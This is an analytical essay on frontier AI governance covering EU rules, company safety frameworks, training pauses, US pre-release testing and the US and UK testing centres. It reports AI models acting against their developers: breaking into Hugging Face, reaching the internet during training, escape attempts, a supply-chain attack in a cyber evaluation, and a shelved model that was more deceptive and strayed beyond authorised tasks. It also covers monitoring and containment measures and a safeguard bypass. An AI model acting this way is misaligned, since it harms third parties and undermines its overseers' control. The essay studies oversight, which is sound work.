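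The best reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that the Act goes beyond one-off reports. Article 72 requires monitoring throughout a system's life, and the Code requires a new assessment when a model gets new tools or people use it in materially different ways. Companies are better placed than officials to watch millions of actions, and few users would want officials reading everything their agents do. On this view, companies should monitor continuously, and regulators should inspect their records and test whether the monitoring works.

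This division of labour is good where the duties apply, but many agents fall outside them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants will need monitoring and logs from December 2027. One that books travel, answers a company's email and pays its bills probably won't, even if it can do as much damage. The model's provider will have duties if the model poses systemic risk, but the firm that built the agent and the company that uses it may have no duty under the Act to keep a record of what the agent did. If something goes wrong, the AI Office could have a recent report on the model but no way to find out which of the agent's actions caused the harm.

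## Safety frameworks that AI companies write and revise themselves

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company judges its most powerful models by criteria in its own safety framework. Leading AI companies were already writing these frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A company uses its framework to decide whether to train a model further, let staff use it or release it. The company also decides when to revise the framework, and Anthropic revised its own five times between February and July 2026.

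### Thresholds and safeguards

In these frameworks, a company names a capability that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it. The company then tests its models at intervals. If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and if those are inadequate, it has to stop developing or deploying the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this pattern in all three of the early policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

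Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Nobody can test either threshold directly, because that would mean letting people try to build the weapon. The company has to infer from safer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves room for judgement.

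Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks easier to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, "effective" computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. After three months, it would have grown 1.7-fold at the normal pace and threefold at the doubled pace, so the difference would show fairly soon. But the company would still have to decide whether automation or extra staff and hardware had caused the faster growth.

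OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every time effective computing power doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the same ninefold annual growth rate, a company would have to test about every four months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now uses two levels of capability, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in the EU and California.

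| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it reassesses models | In periodic Risk Reports, such as the one of August 2026 | Before staff use and before release, with model reports updated at least every six months |
| Who reviews the result | The company, plus at least one outside reviewer once models cross the AI research threshold | An internal advisory group recommends, executives decide and a board committee oversees |
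| Whether internal use counts | Yes, with a review beforehand | Yes, with a review beforehand |
| How the rules change | The company publishes a new version with the changes marked | The company reviews the legal framework yearly and plans to extend the Preparedness Framework |

The six-monthly updates and the yearly review come from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

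Google DeepMind has also revised its Frontier Safety Framework often, publishing three versions in 16 months. In the first, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. In the third, from September 2025, it said that it reviews the safety argument before publicly launching a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

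### Keeping a safety case up to date

California already requires safety cases for driverless cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case for frontier AI covers a system only "in a given context". This limit matters because people may start using the system in a different context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

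Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure. It argues for eight claims about misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions. Two of these are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, and that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company knowing. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on tests of the model's behaviour, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, this could weaken the evidence for several of the claims at the same time. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude may spot mistakes, but its review can't count as independent evidence that Claude is safe.

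In most industries, engineers write the safety case before a product goes into use and rarely update it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching measurements to the claims in a safety case, a method from self-driving cars. Software would check the measurements after release, and when one went outside its limits, the company would have to revise the part of the safety case that depends on it.

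Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its internal systems. In tests, the agent tries to do something forbidden once in every 10,000 hours of work, and monitoring software stops 95% of these attempts. The company expects the agent to do 2,000 one-hour tasks a day. At these rates, the agent would make 0.2 forbidden attempts a day, and 0.01 a day would succeed, or one every 100 days. The company has decided it can tolerate one every 50 days, so the agent passes.

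Two months later, logs show that employees are giving the agent much bigger jobs and the average task lasts 20 hours. The agent now works 40,000 hours a day, so it makes four attempts a day, and one succeeds every five days. The agent and the monitoring software haven't changed. A safety case written once would still contain the figure of 100 days. In a dynamic one, the company would have linked that figure to the average length of a task and set a trigger at two hours, when one attempt would succeed every 50 days. The company could then cap the length of tasks until it had tested longer ones.

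*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests, which changed the standard for later models.

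### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 7 August 2026, weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

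Once OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, it required its strictest security for all work on the model, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the threshold.

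But an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never planned to release that model, and Astra was not involved. No model before Astra had reached the Critical level, so the company's worst incident of the summer came from a model below the threshold at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

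The next pause came a month later, after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times the limit.

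OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added two independent layers of blocking. It also has a central control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system would have helped in September if staff had struggled to find a way to stop the job. If they spent most of the time deciding whether to stop it, the system would have made little difference, and a rule that halted the job automatically would have been more useful. OpenAI now halts a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

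During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore shelved the model over its behaviour, whereas the High and Critical levels measure capabilities. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

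OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke. The paper calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a later goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves to the next.

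| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The model's alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

At the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it trains models without internet access. It considers that risk changes greatly when staff begin using a model, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, it re-examines the alerts raised during staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

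This is staged permission, and it covers the period in which both the July and September incidents happened. An approval just before public release would have come after both. But OpenAI's models advance when the company judges, in its own review, that the evidence is good enough, whereas Utah's pilots advance after a set number of patients and California's cars after a set number of miles. Any employee may propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

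### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Version | Change | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Retesting after six months of fine-tuning improvements, up from three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
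| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for dangerous models no longer has to stop insiders with access to systems that handle the weights | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to halt regardless of what its rivals do | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | New public Roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review | Tighter |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and revised review rules | Hard to judge |

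The effect of the last group of changes is hard to judge because the wording of a threshold doesn't show how close the company's models are to it. A small change may matter a great deal if a model was about to cross the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for quietly weakening the requirement just before it took effect. A company usually learns that a rule is impractical when it first has to follow it, so a late change can be an honest correction. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting an impractical rule or weakening one it would have failed to meet.

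The largest change to Anthropic's policy came in version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, and promises to stay in line with them only when it is confident that the relevant competitors are doing the same.

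Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful of them would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

If four companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3.9%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to about 3.0%. For the pause to make the world less safe, the risk from each of the other three would have to rise above 1.33%. That could happen if they hurried to win the departing company's customers, or if its research had been making them safer. But Anthropic has to show that the effect is this large, and the case against pausing is weakest for short pauses. A company that stops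 for two weeks to repair its containment prevents its own model from escaping, whatever its rivals do, and probably loses little influence.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In the 2025 revision of its safety framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

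*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic won't keep. GovAI values the new Roadmap and Risk Reports, but notes they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Letting companies revise their own rules also weakens their incentive to finish safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped develop the original idea with METR, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company may not train its next model until its safeguards are ready, its engineers have a strong reason to finish them, but less so if everyone knows the company can change the rule instead.

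Anthropic hopes to create some of the same urgency with its Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself and does not consider hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set itself a goal for January 2027: to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, but it keeps the original wording online, so readers can at least check that it didn't change the goal afterwards.

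### Pauses without a rule

Anthropic paused some training even after it had dropped its promise to halt. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it, too, had stopped some training for several weeks because of two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, a model took unauthorised actions during a security test.

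*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also built a tool to block escape attempts and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step. But he wants industry-wide pacing that outsiders can predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

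On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy, so it had not yet added the pause to its written rules. It plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

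These pauses are evidence against the most cynical view of the frameworks, that companies will never accept a delay. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks work, because the companies paused at their own discretion and can resume when they choose, and because the pauses came during a period of public alarm that may not last.

### Resignations and outside criticism

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes the resignation and a response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. These views support the company's assessment of today's models, but they also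 make it more important that its safety framework still works when models become much stronger.

By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The shelved model and the September pause support the second claim. But Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders rely on to judge the company, so his complaint is harder to dismiss than one from someone far removed from that work.

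Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Voluntary frameworks depend heavily on such employees, because staff do most of the testing and are the first to see a breach. Anthropic has a procedure for staff to report breaches and a policy against retaliation. Fewer people will be left to use these protections if the most worried employees resign, but if they stay, the company can cite their presence as a sign that its framework is sound.

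In November, the campaign group Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported at the same time that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

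### A change plan without a regulator

A safety framework resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. In both, a company lists in advance the tests it will run and what it will do with the results. Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray model has a plan that allows an update only if sensitivity is at least 90%, and the new version reaches 88%. The maker can't release it under the plan. To lower the minimum to 85%, it has to ask the FDA. An AI company whose model fails the company's own safety standard can change the standard, publish the new text and release the model.

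A law may require the company to publish its framework, and the EU's AI Office can ask questions about it, but the company does not need anyone's approval to change a threshold. The company also decides whether a model has crossed the existing threshold, and deciding that it has not may be an even easier way to avoid a halt than changing the threshold.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary company commitments the weakest design. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device, so giving it or a similar agency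 power over frontier models would not by itself solve the problem of evaluating them.

Companies also have a fair argument for keeping control of revisions, which is that they learn about new failures first and can respond quickly. OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the July incident, whereas the FDA took more than five years to move from its first discussion paper on change plans to final guidance. An outside body could preserve that speed by letting companies tighten their rules at once and requiring approval only for changes that loosen them. Someone would still have to decide which changes loosen the rules, and this can be difficult, as Anthropic's reworded thresholds show.

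Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want some form of shared or outside control. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has not yet said where the thresholds should be or how a company would pass the checks.

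## Government testing of frontier models before and after release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let the US government test their most capable models before release. Anthropic had announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The order describes the testing as voluntary, but within four weeks the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next one.

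### What the order asks for

The testing covers one danger, a model's ability to break into computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of this ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies. Developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.

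The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The government and the developer choose the partners together. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public release. Under a separate clause, these provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

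A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. The order also doesn't provide for testing a covered model again after release. The agencies have to "maintain" the tests as well as develop them, so they can change the tests and the threshold as models improve. Because the process is classified, most outsiders won't know when they make these changes.

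The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. The scheme also gathers sensitive details about companies' models in federal systems, which hackers may target.

### How voluntary the testing is

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 was already restricted. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

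Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had first begged the company for hours to cooperate. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

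The government therefore has something like withdrawal power over a frontier model, at least if the company runs the model on its own servers. But the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied, so outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown was necessary or whether it should have ended after two days.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. The following week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were now deciding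 which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this on 3 August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained unpublished in mid-October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A large developer can therefore plan its next release around rules that a smaller rival has not seen.

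Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that also excludes models with published weights, the framework omits the models for which testing before release is most valuable, because nobody can withdraw them later.

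Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), had argued in August that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, the export controls on Anthropic showed every other company what might happen if it refused, and OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks later. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June.

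The events of June support Conner, but not conclusively. The Commerce Department acted after Fable 5's release because of a reported flaw, and the framework didn't exist yet, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted only 12 days. A better test would be a company that released a covered model without offering it for review. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary after all.

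The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect. A robotaxi company that loses its permit in California can get a prompt hearing, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A mandatory licence would have needed authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke. Conner worries that an administration could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current rules would give the public no way to find out.

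### One agency that sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the tests are faulty, nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to notice. The order has other agencies help develop the tests, but the NSA's director makes the final decision.

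The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and developers don't fund them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a rejected hospital or bank could see why it didn't qualify.

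The second proposal would cost little and would remove much of the room for favouritism. The first would help less than it seems. The research centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. They could still catch technical mistakes, such as a test that a model fails only because the testers gave it too little time.

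The Atlantic Council article proposes moving the main evaluation role from the intelligence agencies to NIST's own testing centre. The Commerce Department could then restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from the centre. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which ended on day 19, but the written finding might have, because Anthropic could have contested it. However, companies may tell the centre less if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown. To address this, the article recommends that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

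### The American and British testing centres

NIST's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to reflect the president's preferred term for AI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023. The table draws on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the AI Security Institute's description of itself and news reports.

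| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unit of the Commerce Department that works through voluntary agreements | Government research organisation with no legal power to demand access |
| Access to models | Agreements with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Early access that developers grant voluntarily |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 100 technical staff |
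| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Tests before release | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and unwanted behaviour |
| Tests after release | The same risks, plus security flaws and hidden foreign influence in rivals' models | Repeats tests on released models, and compares open models with closed ones |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None |

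In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and it would benefit from both. In April the Commerce Department hired and fired a director within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

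In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The cyber director's office helped design the framework, so the people who test models would answer to someone with a stake in how well the framework appears to work.

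The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August; advice on handling incidents during training and testing; and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, which is open for comment until February 2027. But all the models named in the list from 2025 and 2026 are Chinese. The British institute has published results for three American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

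The British institute has money and staff but depends on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warns that its early access is under threat. The institute passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. If a developer ignores the findings, the institute can publish its results but cannot delay the release.

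In November, a parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of legal access to models and the lack of a "power to stop" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government had already proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The government's two positions are compatible, since it can want the power to test a model without requiring tests of every developer's models.

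Reynolds argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a British law might only cut Britain off from the best models. That is a real risk for a medium-sized market. But Britain could also lose its voluntary early access without passing any law if the American framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question. The EU, by contrast, has legal power to demand access but few staff to run the tests.

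### What the tests have found

In July 2026, the two centres tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The centres published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In the first test, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In the second test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text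 that models read and write).

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

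The report correctly describes Kimi K3 as significantly below the frontier, but the model's single complete attack matters more than its average performance. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Anyone with the published weights and enough computing power could keep trying. Neither government could stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, so the test's practical use was in helping defenders decide what to prepare for.

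Both centres have repeatedly found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI reported this gap for DeepSeek's models in 2025 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*), and again in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind overall (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The gap is narrowing on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it was 4 to 7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

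If that gap persists, restricting a closed model because it is too good at hacking gives defenders about half a year. After that, an open model, which no government can withdraw, will probably have a similar ability. The restriction achieves little unless defenders use the delay to repair their systems, which is the best argument for giving trusted partners early access.

The tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by about 16% during a 30-day review and 2.4-fold in six months. By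 December, most new frontier models could meet a threshold that only one exceptional model met in June. The newest models are also starting to exceed the limits of the institute's tests, so it will need harder ones to tell them apart.

A model's measured ability can rise after release even if the developer doesn't change it. The institute found that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. If evaluators set a low limit, they may clear a model that becomes dangerous once computing is cheaper or a determined user spends more. They could catch this by repeating the test with a higher limit every few months, which is a very simple form of continuous evaluation.

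Testing carries risks of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and published an evaluation of similar behaviour in simulations, where another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, behaved this way more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A government that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will also need to pay for safer places to run them.

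### Approval before release

Some writers want governments to go much further and treat frontier models like new drugs. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has judged the evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes this for only the largest AI projects. A company would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue after that. Salvador cites the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as proof that such a system can work.

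The main attraction is that the company must produce the evidence before anyone is exposed to the product, which matters most when withdrawing the product can't undo the harm. Salvador also identifies five difficulties: companies may deploy models without permission, regulators have to specify when a model is ready, experiments on models may be unreliable, harmless models need a quick way out of the process, and the system must not become too burdensome.

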